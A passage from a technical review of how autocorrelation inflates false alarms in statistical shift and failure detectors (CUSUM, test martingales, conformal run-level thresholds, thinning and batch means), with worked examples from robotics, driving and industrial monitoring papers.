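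average run length ≈ (V/2k²)(eᶜ − 1 − c), with c = 2kh/V.

The dependence enters only through V. In the 1970s Bagshaw and Johnson proved that sums of autocorrelated observations from a broad class of models approach such a path when rescaled, and Byrd (1980), in *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures*, sets out the formula they derived from this. A real CUSUM moves in jumps and overshoots its boundaries. The usual correction for this, due to the statistician David Siegmund, replaces h with h + 1.166√V:

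c = 2k(h + 1.166√V)/V.

For independent scores, V = 1 and c = 6.17, which gives an average run length of about 940 observations. Exact numerical methods give about 930. When φ = 0.5, V = 3 and c = 2.34, and the average run length drops to about 42.

| φ | V | Approximate average run length | At 20 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 16 million | 9.5 days |
| −0.2 | 0.67 | 10,000 | 8 minutes |
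| 0 | 1 | 940 | 47 seconds |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 400 | 20 seconds |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 200 | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 | 3 | 42 | 2 seconds |

An autocorrelation of 0.1, which many engineers would ignore, cuts the average run length by more than half. V has such a large effect because it divides the exponent. For the same reason, a small error in the estimate of V can put the average run length far from its target. Similarly, Byrd reports that Bagshaw and Johnson found the average run length to be sensitive to slight errors in the standard deviation, and more so when k is positive. Raising h restores the average run length but slows detection.

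The approximation is poor when the correlation is strong. At φ = 0.9 it gives an average run length of 6 observations, which is too short. For S to climb from 0 to 5 in exactly six steps, the six scores must average at least 1.33, which has a 7% chance. Even counting climbs that start later or finish sooner, fewer than one unchanged stream in ten would set off the alarm within six observations. The continuous path can reach the threshold at once because V is large, but each real score has a standard deviation of only 1, so the sum takes longer to get there. The approximation probably has the same flaw to a lesser degree at φ = 0.5, where the true average run length is likely to be longer than 42 but still far below 940.

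Published tables avoid this problem. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) uses integral equations and Markov chains to compute average run lengths numerically for a first-order autoregression with additional random error. That model suits sensor data better than a pure autoregression, because measurement noise is often independent even when the underlying state is not. The paper shows that correlation can have a significant effect, and a designer can look up a setting in its tables. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* derives a closed formula for a related chart by treating the chart's score as a random walk with correlated steps.

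For an important design, simulation is the safest way to estimate the extra false alarms. The engineer fits a model to the recorded scores, uses it to simulate streams with no distribution shift, and averages the times to the first alarm. This takes many streams because the standard deviation of the time to a false alarm is about as large as its mean. Larsen and colleagues used 21,512 simulated runs per setting to estimate an average run length of 370 observations to within 5, with 95% confidence.

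### Alarms that look at single values

Autocorrelation lengthens the average run length of some charts. A Shewhart chart with correct limits of ±3 standard deviations signals on 0.27% of unchanged frames whatever the autocorrelation, because each signal depends on only one frame. But autocorrelation makes the signals cluster. At φ = 0.9, a frame above the upper limit has about a 45% chance of being followed by another. Because the same number of signals falls into fewer clusters, the first one takes longer on average than the 370 frames it takes with independent data. Larsen and colleagues warn that the usual calculation of average run length, one divided by the signal probability, assumes independence. For this chart, it underestimates the average wait for the first false alarm.

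Three-sigma limits are no longer safe if the engineer estimates the standard deviation from the differences between successive frames, a common practice in factories. Autocorrelation makes those differences small, so the estimate is only √(1 − φ) times the true value. At φ = 0.5, limits meant to be at three standard deviations are actually at 2.1, and 3.4% of unchanged frames fall outside them, rising to 34% at φ = 0.9. *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods* (Chin, 2008) explains more generally that positive autocorrelation typically increases the variance of the charted statistic, so limits calculated for independent data are too narrow.

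Many alarms lie between the two extremes. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) replaces its value z with (1 − λ)z + λx at each new score x, so old scores gradually lose their influence. For an autoregression, dependence multiplies the variance of z by [1 + φ(1 − λ)]/[1 − φ(1 − λ)]. With λ = 0.1 and φ = 0.5, this factor is 2.6, which raises the chance that z is outside three-sigma limits set for independent scores at a given frame from 0.27% to 6.5%. With λ = 1, the EWMA uses only the newest score and the factor is 1.

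*Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found that the EWMA's ability to detect shifts in the mean "is quite robust to data correlation". This doesn't rule out extra false alarms, since a chart can detect shifts as quickly as before while signaling far more often when nothing has changed.

### How a test martingale fails

A small example with perception errors shows that a test martingale is no more robust, even though its guarantee holds over an unlimited horizon.

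Let E be 1 if the network misjudges a frame and 0 if it doesn't. In the recordings, 10% of frames are errors, and the alarm should sound when the rate rises. Multiply the running score M at each frame by

1 + 2(E − 0.1),

which is 2.8 after an error and 0.8 otherwise. If errors are independent with probability 0.1, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. M is then a test martingale, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

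If the errors instead cluster, a frame might be an error with probability 0.6 after an error and 0.0444 after a correct frame. The long-run error rate is still 10%, because 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.0444 = 0.1, so the marginal null is true and no shift has occurred. But the expected multiplier is now 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 2 after an error and 0.89 after a correct frame.

To follow the expected score, split it into two parts. Let u be the contribution of all histories that end in an error and v that of all histories that end in a correct frame. At each step they change as follows:

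u′ = 2.8 × (0.6 u + 0.0444 v) = 1.68 u + 0.124 v

v′ = 0.8 × (0.4 u + 0.9556 v) = 0.32 u + 0.764 v

The four coefficients form a two-by-two matrix with trace 2.444 and determinant 1.244. Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 2.444λ + 1.244 = 0, so they are 1.72 and 0.72. The larger one soon dominates, after which the expected score grows by a factor of 1.72 per frame. After 20 frames, or one second of driving, the expected score is about 14,500, when it should have stayed at 1.

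The expected score exaggerates the practical problem, because a few histories with long error clusters account for nearly all of it. In a typical history M shrinks by about 9% per frame. The chance of a false alarm requires a different calculation, which looks for a power of M that is a fair game under the clustered errors. Such a power exists if the score also gets a weight for the latest frame. Let

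N = w · M^0.246, with w = 1.67 after an error and w = 1 after a correct frame.

After a correct frame, the expected value of N is multiplied by 0.0444 × 2.8^0.246 × 1.67 + 0.9556 × 0.8^0.246, which is 1, so it stays the same. The corresponding calculation after an error also gives 1.

N starts at 1.07 on average, because the frame before the test began was an error with probability 0.1. If M never reaches 100, both M and N eventually shrink to zero. If M reaches 100, it does so on an error and lands between 100 and 280, so N lands between 5.18 and 6.67. Because N is a fair game, its expected final value equals its expected starting value. The probability of an alarm is therefore between 1.07/6.67 and 1.07/5.18, or between 16% and 21%, instead of at most 1%.

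Smaller bets delay false alarms but don't reduce their probability to α. For very small bets, log M behaves like the continuous path used for the CUSUM, and the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is about α^(1/D), where D is the variance factor. The errors here have an autocorrelation of 0.556, so D is 3.5. At α = 0.01, the chance of a false alarm is therefore about 0.01^(1/3.5), or 27%.

This rule of thumb also fits the simulated forecasting data of Han, Li and colleagues surprisingly well. If the 96 terms in each of their scores have equal weight, the correlation falls linearly to zero over 96 steps and D = 96. For α = 0.05 the rule gives 97%, or 58 of 60 runs, and they observed 58 or 59. The close match must be partly luck, because their alarm used bets on ranks and their runs were finite.

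The CUSUM version of the martingale, with a threshold of 10,000, also raises false alarms more often than it was designed to. Nine errors in a row multiply M by 10,578, which is enough to trigger the alarm, and clusters at least that long begin about once every 1,500 frames. False alarms therefore occur on average at least once every 75 seconds, compared with the intended 500.

### What happens on a camera stream

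Cai and Koutsoukos's closed-loop braking system has the same problem. They tried two ways to keep the martingale from rising on ordinary frames.

Their first workaround tests each frame separately. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it with some randomness, produces several variants of the current frame, often ten. The alarm compares each variant with the frame, converts the differences into p-values and combines them in a martingale that restarts at every frame. Its bets have the form εp^(ε−1), averaged over all ε between 0 and 1. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the variants are exchangeable, so the p-values are independent.

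The ten variants are generated with independent randomness, but they all come from one frame. If the network rebuilds that frame poorly, all ten will differ from it and have small p-values. All ten p-values can therefore be 0.01 or less nearly as often as a single one is, which is about once in 100 frames. If the p-values were independent, this would happen once in 10²⁰ frames. When all ten are 0.01, the martingale is about 180 million.

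A single frame does not trigger the alarm, because Cai and Koutsoukos feed the logarithm of the martingale into a CUSUM. In one of their settings, each frame adds the logarithm minus 6 to the sum, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 156. A frame with ten p-values of 0.01 adds 13 to the sum, so 12 such frames in a row, or 0.6 seconds of driving, trigger the alarm. Because the CUSUM adds up evidence from successive frames, the dependence that the fresh start removed affects the alarm again.

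The second workaround, the sliding window, uses one p-value from each of the last ten frames. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that these p-values may not be independent or uniformly distributed. One of their thresholds for this version is 14. If it applies to the logarithm of the martingale, as in their plots, ten p-values of about 0.02 are enough to reach it. If the frames are independent, the chance of reaching it in a given window is below one in a million. If the ten frames are nearly identical, the window amounts to a single observation, and the chance is close to 2%. The actual chance is between these two, depending on how fast the scene changes, and the theory behind the martingale doesn't give a narrower range.

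Both versions performed well in practice. Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 92 runs with heavier rain, and both versions detected the change in every run, with an average delay of 12 to 21 frames. Whether the 108 unchanged runs produced any false alarms depended on small changes in the threshold. With five variants per frame, raising the threshold from 42 to 49 eliminated the two false alarms and added two frames to the average delay.

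They searched for a threshold that would give an average delay below 25 frames, and they mention no separate set of runs for this search. If they used the same runs for the search and the final count, the count is biased downward, because the threshold may have been fitted to those particular runs. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, 108 runs would be weak evidence, since at about 7 seconds each they total less than 13 minutes of driving. Seeing no false alarms in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 14 an hour.

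A threshold chosen by search also depends on the autocorrelation of the runs used in the search. Cai and Koutsoukos tuned their threshold on one simulated scenario with one controller. A road with more signs could produce more long sequences of small p-values. So could a controller that brakes earlier and keeps the car in front of each sign for longer. The same threshold would then give a different false-alarm rate, even if the overall distribution of image scores stayed the same.

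## Setting the threshold from whole runs

Many systems work in separate runs, such as braking manoeuvres, landings or grasps, so engineers can set the alarm threshold from whole runs instead of single frames. The runs have to be exchangeable, but the frames within a run may depend on each other in any way. Continuous streams need other methods.

### A threshold from each run's peak score

Suppose there are n reference runs, and the designer accepts a false-alarm probability of α per run.

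1. Choose the score without using these runs. It can be a raw image score, a CUSUM or a martingale, as long as it restarts with each run.
2. Calculate the score at every frame of each reference run and keep only the largest value, the peak.
3. Sort the n peaks. The threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In operation, sound the alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

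With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest peak, because 0.95 × 100 = 95. The alarm sounds during a new run exactly when that run's peak exceeds this threshold. If the runs are exchangeable, the new peak is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 peaks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a 5% probability. Autocorrelation between frames within a run doesn't change this result, because the argument only requires whole runs to be exchangeable.

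The procedure would also suit the alarms that Cai and Koutsoukos built for their braking car. They could have chosen the other settings on separate runs, recorded the CUSUM's peak in each of their 108 unchanged runs, and used the 104th smallest peak as the threshold instead of searching for one. The false-alarm probability would then be at most 5% per run, even though the CUSUM adds up correlated evidence.

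Setting the threshold from whole runs makes the test less sensitive when runs differ a lot from each other. In the earlier example of an image score with a lighting offset, a 5% test on the average of 100 frames gave a false alarm in 74% of unchanged runs. Calibrating on whole runs reduces this to 5% by moving the limits from 0.28 to about 1.65 on either side of the mean. A real shift of 1.41, which is one standard deviation of a single score, then triggers the alarm in only about 39% of runs, because within a single run it looks much like unusual lighting.

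### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold must exceed the highest ordinary score anywhere in the run, so it is needlessly high in phases where ordinary scores are low. Functional conformal prediction replaces it with a threshold that varies over the run. Robot developers use this method as a failure monitor for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor is meant to sound an alarm before a run ends in failure.

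Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained such a monitor and calibrated it on successful runs that they had kept out of training. They first bring all runs to the same length by repeating the last score of the shorter ones. From 30% of the runs they calculate the mean score μ(t) at each time step t and a spread σ(t), the largest distance from the mean at that step after excluding outlying runs. Each of the remaining runs then gets a single number,

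D = the largest value of [s(t) − μ(t)]/σ(t) over the whole run,

where s(t) is its score at step t. If h is the threshold that the peak procedure gives for these values of D, the alarm sounds when s(t) reaches μ(t) + hσ(t).

The method is the peak procedure applied to standardised scores. If μ and σ are poor estimates, the alarm loses sensitivity, but the false-alarm limit still holds because the second group of runs sets h. For example, if successful runs have a mean score of 0.1 and a spread of 0.05 early on, and 0.4 and 0.2 near the end, then with h = 1.2 the threshold rises from 0.16 to 0.64. This threshold catches an early score of 0.3, which a constant threshold of 0.64 would miss.

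Park and colleagues tested three kinds of threshold on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it doesn't flag. On tasks held out from the monitor's training, balanced accuracy for the robot model π₀ was 0.89 with the curve, 0.70 with a constant calibrated threshold, and 0.71 with a threshold fixed at 0.5 without calibration. For OpenVLA, another robot model, the curve and the constant calibrated threshold both reached 0.83. The curve's benefit therefore depends on how much a model's ordinary scores change during a run. Balanced accuracy combines false alarms and missed failures, so these figures can't show whether the false-alarm limit held. Park and colleagues note that exchangeability is only approximate when the calibration runs come from other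 tasks.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms in simulated runs where the light, the objects, the camera or the robot's condition changed without notice. The target was a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. SAFE, an earlier monitor with a fixed curve of this kind, raised false alarms in 8.2% to 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the set of tasks. The paper's own monitor raised them in 8.2% to 8.9%.

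Their threshold starts as the conformal threshold for the peaks of successful runs. After each later success, it rises by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the run set off an alarm and falls by 0.005 if it didn't, so nine successes without an alarm offset one false alarm. After N successes, the share with false alarms is guaranteed to be within 21/N of the target, or about two percentage points after 1,000. This average can hide periods with more false alarms. When the light and the objects changed together, the monitor's false-alarm rate was 19% to 37%.

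The guarantee holds for any sequence of scores, including scores from a changed environment. This makes the rule useful for a failure monitor but unsuitable for a shift alarm. If a lasting change raises the scores of successful runs, the threshold rises until only about 10% of them exceed it, so the alarm adapts to the shift it was meant to report.

### Calibrating on windows or on whole runs

Calibrating on single windows of data provides many more samples than calibrating on whole runs, because even a few runs contain thousands of windows. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compares the two methods on simulated jet engines. A neural network estimates an engine's remaining life from its last 30 operating cycles. The monitor looks for tampered sensor data by comparing each estimate with the last k estimates it accepted, since remaining life can't rise and can fall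 by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. Successive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from exchangeable.

The monitor was supposed to flag at most 5% of untampered windows. The table gives the share it actually flagged on 100 test engines.

| Accepted estimates compared (k) | Calibrated on windows | Calibrated on whole engine histories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
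| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the excess to a feedback effect. The monitor leaves a flagged estimate out of its history, so it compares the next estimates with outdated ones and may flag those too. With k = 5, a tenth of the engines had about a third or more of their windows flagged. Calibration on windows misses this effect because it assumes that the monitor accepts every window.

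To calibrate on whole histories, they run the actual monitor on each of m engines and record the share L of windows it flags. They then widen the threshold until

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ 0.05.

With 50 engines, the average share has to be at most 3.1%. Because a wider threshold can occasionally flag more windows, the method uses the largest share found at the given threshold or any wider one. Some of the improvement in the table may be due to additional data, since the window thresholds came from ten engines, while the whole-history thresholds also used 50 of the test engines.

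Their guarantee is also weaker than a limit on false alarms per run. The test engines had about 100 windows each, so a 5% share would allow about five flagged windows in every engine, and every run could contain a false alarm. An engineer who wants to limit the probability of any alarm in a run can set L to 1 if the monitor flags at least one window and to 0 otherwise. For a score that doesn't depend on the threshold, the formula then gives the peak procedure. With 99 runs, the threshold is the 95th smallest peak, which allows four runs to exceed it.

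### Greenberg and Mannor's bootstrap of whole episodes

The peak procedure limits false alarms in one run, but an operator may want to limit them over a longer period, and a slow decline may show only across several runs. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) addressed both problems in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. They studied controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which receive a numerical reward at every step and learn to collect as much reward as possible. Once a controller was trained, they kept it fixed and monitored its rewards for signs of decline.

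One of their test systems was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional cheetah that has to run as fast as possible. They recorded 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each and found that rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. The correlation between two steps depended on both the gap between them and when in the episode they occurred, and the variance also changed during the episode. A first-order autoregression can't describe such data because its correlations depend only on the gap.

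Greenberg and Mannor therefore treat an episode of T steps as a single observation with T components. From the reference episodes they estimate its mean and its covariance matrix Σ, which contains the covariance of every pair of steps. If a change lowers the expected reward by the same amount at every step, and the rewards are jointly normal, the most powerful test uses the weighted sum

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X,

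where X is the list of rewards and 1 is a list of ones. The alarm sounds when s is too low.

The inverse matrix gives less weight to noisy steps and accounts for correlation between steps. If an episode has two independent steps with variances 1 and 4, their weights are 1 and 1/4. If both mean rewards fall by ε, the weighted sum falls by 1.25ε and has a standard deviation of √1.25, so it shifts by 1.12ε standard deviations. The plain sum falls by 2ε and has a standard deviation of √5, so it shifts by 0.89ε standard deviations. Greenberg and Mannor prove that even without normality, the weighted test is at least as powerful as a test of the plain mean when the data cover many episodes. The advantage can be large. In Pendulum, where the controller must keep a pendulum upright, the variance of some steps was up to about 100,000 times that of others.

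To set the threshold, they resample whole episodes:

1. Draw episodes at random, with replacement, from the reference data and join them into an artificial stream.
2. Run every planned test on this stream at every planned time, and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For a false-alarm probability of 5%, use the value that the smallest p-value falls below in 5% of the streams.

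Each drawn episode keeps its internal dependence, and recording the smallest p-value accounts for the repeated testing. Test windows can begin or end in the middle of an episode, so the test can raise an alarm before an episode finishes. But joining random episodes assumes they are independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The threshold is also only an estimate, whereas the peak procedure has an exact limit for any number of runs.

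Greenberg and Mannor ran experiments on three simulated systems. They allowed a 5% false-alarm probability per block of 30 or 50 episodes and tested 100 blocks under each condition.

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes per block | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Test times per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |
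| Episodes covered by each test | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |

A HalfCheetah block has 2,000 test times with two windows each, so a single statistic has 4,000 chances to raise a false alarm. The false-alarm rate in unchanged blocks was still close to 5% for all the tests, including a plain CUSUM and a test of the mean. A CUSUM can therefore keep its stated rate on strongly dependent data if its threshold is set from whole episodes. This is only a rough check because it used 100 blocks, and five false alarms in 100 blocks would be compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%.

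The tests differed much more in what they detected. In all three systems, Greenberg and Mannor raised the control cost, a penalty for the effort the controller uses. Their tests detected the change in every block, usually within a few episodes, while the three standard tests (the mean, the CUSUM and Hotelling's T²) detected it far less often. In Pendulum, the test of the mean missed the decline even when the control cost had tripled. In HalfCheetah, the late steps are noisier, and in some conditions the three standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of one episode than with ten full episodes.

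The weighted test can fail when a change lowers some rewards but slightly raises the ones with the largest weights. This happened when Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pendulum's pole. They recommend running a variant of their test in parallel with the mean and Hotelling's T², which together gave at least reasonable results under every condition. The method also needs many episodes to estimate Σ, although 300 were enough for reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

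### One data point per episode or environment

A simpler way to handle dependence within runs is to keep only one observation from each run. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, did this with a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera. They picked one image at random from each taxiing sequence of about 30. They point out that several unusual images from one sequence may be no stronger evidence of a shift than a single unusual image.

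Their alarm pairs the image from each new episode with one from a reference episode, and a neural network picks the newer of the two. If nothing has changed, the network has a 50% chance of being right. A running score M starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after a correct answer and by 0.54 after a wrong one, two factors that average to 1. The alarm sounds when M reaches 100, for a stated false-alarm probability of 1%. After each answer, the network trains further with the new image, so it can learn to recognise shifts that the reference data didn't contain.

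In one experiment, the reference images came from the morning and afternoon and the new ones from the evening. The alarm sounded after 14.5 episodes on average and detected the change in all 100 trials. A conformal test martingale took 161 episodes and missed the change in 34 trials. With features from a trained neural network, it took 37 episodes and missed the change once. In simulated time, the alarm sounded at 5:12 pm on average, and the aircraft began to fail consistently after about 6:20 pm. Even a perfect network needs 13 episodes to reach the threshold, because 12 correct answers in a row bring M only to about 95. Luo and colleagues therefore intend the alarm for gradual changes over many episodes, not for sudden danger within one.

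Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, made each environment one data point and recorded only how well the robot performed in it. In one experiment a robot arm learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs. A failed grasp costs 1 and a successful one 0. From the training results they derived an upper bound of 0.1 on the expected cost for similar mugs, valid with 99% confidence. After n new objects with average cost c, their alarm sounds if

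c − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) − 0.1 > 0.

The square root term accounts for random variation in the new grasps. With δ′ = 0.04, the total false-alarm probability is at most 5%, because there is also a 1% chance that the bound of 0.1 is wrong. Three failures in four grasps give 0.75 − 0.63 − 0.1 = 0.02, which is just enough to raise an alarm.

When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the alarm sounded after four bowls in simulation and three with a real arm. But the 5% limit applies to a single test with a number of objects fixed in advance. To test after each of ten grasps, the designer could use δ′ = 0.004 every time, but the alarm would then need at least four failures in a row to sound. Harmless changes, such as new colours, don't set off an alarm based on cost, but it sounds only after performance has declined, whereas the image-based alarm can sound earlier.

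### Fair coin flips and the martingale

Luo and colleagues support their 1% limit with two lemmas, and the second is false as stated. Let Y be 1 if the network picks the newer image and 0 if it doesn't. The first lemma, which is correct, is that for exchangeable data Y is a fair coin flip, whatever the network. The second is that if the flips are exchangeable and each is fair, M is a martingale.

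A counterexample is the sequence produced by tossing a fair coin once and copying the result forever. The sequence is all ones or all zeros, with probability one half each. It is exchangeable, since reordering changes nothing, and each value taken alone has the distribution of a fair coin flip. But if the first value is 1, every later value is also 1, so M grows by a factor of 1.46 at each step and passes 100 at the 13th. The false-alarm probability is therefore 50% instead of 1%.

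The proof legitimately describes the flips as independent given a hidden variable Z, the coin's true bias, but then goes wrong by averaging over Z as if the earlier flips revealed nothing about it. In the counterexample, the first flip reveals Z completely. The lemma shows only that each flip is fair on its own (the marginal null), whereas a martingale requires each flip to be fair given all the earlier ones (the conditional null).

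The pairing procedure can provide this stronger property if each reference image is used only once. Suppose the network will next compare new image A with reference image B, and neither has appeared before. If all the episodes are exchangeable, swapping A and B leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. So given everything that happened earlier and the two images without their labels, each image is equally likely to be the new one. The network's training depends only on earlier data, so its answer is correct with probability one half given the past. M is then a martingale, and the 1% limit holds.

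This argument fails if the procedure reuses reference images. Suppose the network treats darker images as newer, and the reference set happens to contain mostly bright ones. The network will answer correctly more than half the time even though nothing has changed, and each correct answer makes the next more likely. Luo and colleagues draw the partner at random from a held-back set and don't mention removing it. Their test without a shift had 200 new episodes and 200 reference episodes, but they needed some of the reference episodes for training, so any trial that ran to the end must have reused some partners.

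The damage is probably small in this case. If they held back a third of the 200 episodes and the network always ranked images the same way, the false-alarm probability is roughly 2%. They observed two false alarms in 300 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 2.4%. Drawing partners without replacement restores the guarantee but requires a different held-back reference episode for every new one.

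### When whole-run calibration fails

The most common obstacle is having too few runs. The peak procedure needs at least 1/α − 1 of them, which is 19 for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the rank given by the formula is higher than the number of peaks, and the only valid threshold is infinite. In tests on real robot arms, Jadhav and colleagues had only five calibration runs for each monitor, set the target at 50% and reported no false-alarm rate.

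Even with enough runs, the limit on the false-alarm probability holds only on average over possible sets of reference runs. An engineer has only one set, and its threshold may be too low by chance. With 99 independent runs and α = 0.05, the true false-alarm probability is between 1.7% and 10% for 95% of such sets. This range narrows with more runs but not with more frames per run.

Runs can also depend on each other because they share weather, equipment or gradual wear. Suppose half the variance of the peaks comes from the day's weather and half from the individual run, both normally distributed. If all 99 reference runs come from one day, a nominal 5% threshold gives a false-alarm probability of about 17% on another day. If they are spread over many days, the average rate is close to 5%, but the false alarms cluster on the days with the worst weather. It is safest to treat the whole day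 as the unit, although 99 runs from five days then count as only five units. Similarly, an alarm calibrated on three robots has only three independent examples of the hardware.

Changing the controller can make the reference runs useless. In the lane-keeping example, suppose the alarm monitors the car's distance from the centre of the lane over 140 frames, and engineers calibrate it to a 5% false-alarm rate per run with φ = 0.5. If they then retune the controller so that φ = 0.9, the alarm sounds in more than nine runs out of ten, even though the wind is the same. A new threshold set from new runs restores the false-alarm rate, but the score may now separate failed runs from successful ones less well, which no threshold can fix. When Jadhav and colleagues switched the task or the version of the robot's neural network, the probability that a failed run's score peaked higher than a successful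 run's fell from 0.62 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

A smaller mismatch may do little harm. Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated their engine monitor on simulated engines with smoothly varying errors, then used it on engines that switched between operating conditions. The monitor flagged 4.0% of windows on average, below the 5% target, though one of ten repetitions reached 6.1%.

Using failure monitors as shift alarms creates a further problem. Developers usually calibrate these monitors on successful runs, so the limit on false alarms applies only to those runs. In Park and colleagues' simulations, the robot model π₀ succeeded in 84.2% of its runs. If a monitor raises an alarm in 5% of successful runs and 90% of failed ones, it does so in 18% of all runs when nothing has changed (0.842 × 0.05 + 0.158 × 0.9). For a shift alarm, the reference set should include ordinary failures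 in their usual proportion. But including them raises the threshold into the range of scores that failures produce, so a score designed to predict failure may be a poor choice for detecting shift.

A 5% limit per run allows 50 expected false alarms in 1,000 runs. A fleet that completes 100 runs a day would have about five a day. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 1,000 runs to 1%, the designer could set α = 0.00001, but the peak procedure then needs at least 99,999 reference runs. Greenberg and Mannor's bootstrap can target a block of 1,000 episodes directly, but it never generates an episode more extreme than those on record. A martingale with one data point per run, such as Luo and colleagues' alarm with fresh partners, limits the probability of any false alarm across all runs to 1%. It needs evidence from several runs before it can sound, so it can't replace an alarm that has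 to stop a car within the current run.

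## Thinning, batching and resampling a continuous stream

A pump in a chemical plant or a camera on a warehouse robot may run for weeks without a natural break. Its data form one long stream, so engineers can't set an alarm threshold by ranking whole runs. They have to either reduce the autocorrelation before testing the data or account for it when they set the threshold.

### Thinning

Thinning means keeping one frame in every g. In the lane-keeping example with φ = 0.9, frames g apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵍ, which first drops below 0.05 at g = 29. At 20 frames a second, the alarm then receives a frame every 1.45 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 40 metres in that time.

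Thinning 2,900 consecutive frames to 100 discards 97% of the frames but much less of the information, because neighbouring frames largely repeat each other. The full set estimates a mean about as precisely as 153 independent frames would, and the thinned set about as precisely as 91, so thinning loses about 40% of the information about the mean.

The correlation of 0.047 left by a gap of 29 frames still affects a CUSUM. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the run-length formula gives an average of about 620 kept frames before a false alarm, compared with 940 for independent data. A gap of 44 frames lowers the correlation to 0.01 and raises the average to about 860. Detection is slow with either gap. A shift of one standard deviation takes about ten kept frames to trigger the alarm, or 14 seconds with a gap of 29.

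The gaps between kept values are much longer in slow processes. In *A model-free Shewhart individuals control chart for autocorrelated data*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues monitored the pressure and liquid level in an industrial distillation column, measured every 5 seconds. They averaged the measurements in groups of 45, then kept every fifth average for the pressure and every twelfth for the level. The kept averages were about 19 minutes apart for the pressure and 45 minutes apart for the level.

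Running several thinned charts side by side, each with a different starting point, checks every average instead of discarding some. In simulations with φ = 0.8, the combined charts took an average of 94 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation. An ordinary Shewhart chart with accurate limits took 93, and its average run length when nothing changed was practically the same. Thinning didn't help here because a Shewhart chart tests each value separately and requires only a good estimate of the values' spread.

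Ma and colleagues also accept any gap at which the correlation is below 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 would do little harm to a Shewhart chart, but it would cut the average run length of the CUSUM described above from 940 to about 70. Alarms that accumulate evidence also need stricter thresholds if they run side by side. To keep the total false-alarm probability of 29 interleaved martingales at 1%, each threshold has to rise from 100 to 2,900.

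Thinning can fail even when the kept readings are uncorrelated, because they can still be dependent. Suppose a car's deviations from the lane centre have a standard deviation of 0.6 in calm air and 1.28 in gusts, and each condition occurs half the time and lasts for several minutes. If deviations to the left and right are equally likely regardless of earlier readings, the thinned readings are uncorrelated, but their squares are not. Suppose also that an alarm tests whether the average square of 100 kept readings differs from its long-run value of 1, with limits meant to give 5% false alarms. It will sound in about 95% of the windows that fall within a single condition. Engineers should check the autocorrelation of the quantity the alarm averages, here the squares.

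### Batch means

Batching replaces every m successive frames with their mean, so that all the frames contribute. For a first-order autoregression, neighbouring batch means have the correlation

r = φ(1 − φᵐ)² / [m(1 − φ²) − 2φ(1 − φᵐ)].

At φ = 0.9, the correlation r between adjacent batch means is 0.12 for batches of 50 frames and 0.05 for batches of 100. It falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the batch length, much more slowly than with thinning, because the frames on either side of a boundary remain as similar as before and only make up a smaller share of a longer batch. However, averaging 100 frames reduces the standard deviation to 0.41 times that of a single frame.

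The alarm can sound only at the end of a batch, and a batch of 100 frames takes 5 seconds. A change late in a batch barely moves the mean. Averaging also hides short disturbances. A disturbance that raises the score by three standard deviations for one second raises the mean of 100 frames by only 1.4 of the mean's own standard deviations.

Engineers often treat batch means as normally distributed, which is risky if the batches are only just long enough to remove the correlation. Lee (2011), in *New Control Charts for Monitoring Univariate Autocorrelated Processes and High-Dimensional Profiles*, tested a chart by Runger and Willemain that signals when a single batch mean falls outside limits based on a normal distribution. Its batches are long enough to reduce the correlation between neighbouring batch means to 0.1, which takes 58 observations per batch at φ = 0.9. With normally distributed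 data, the chart's average run length was 10,200 to 11,100 observations, against a target of 10,000.

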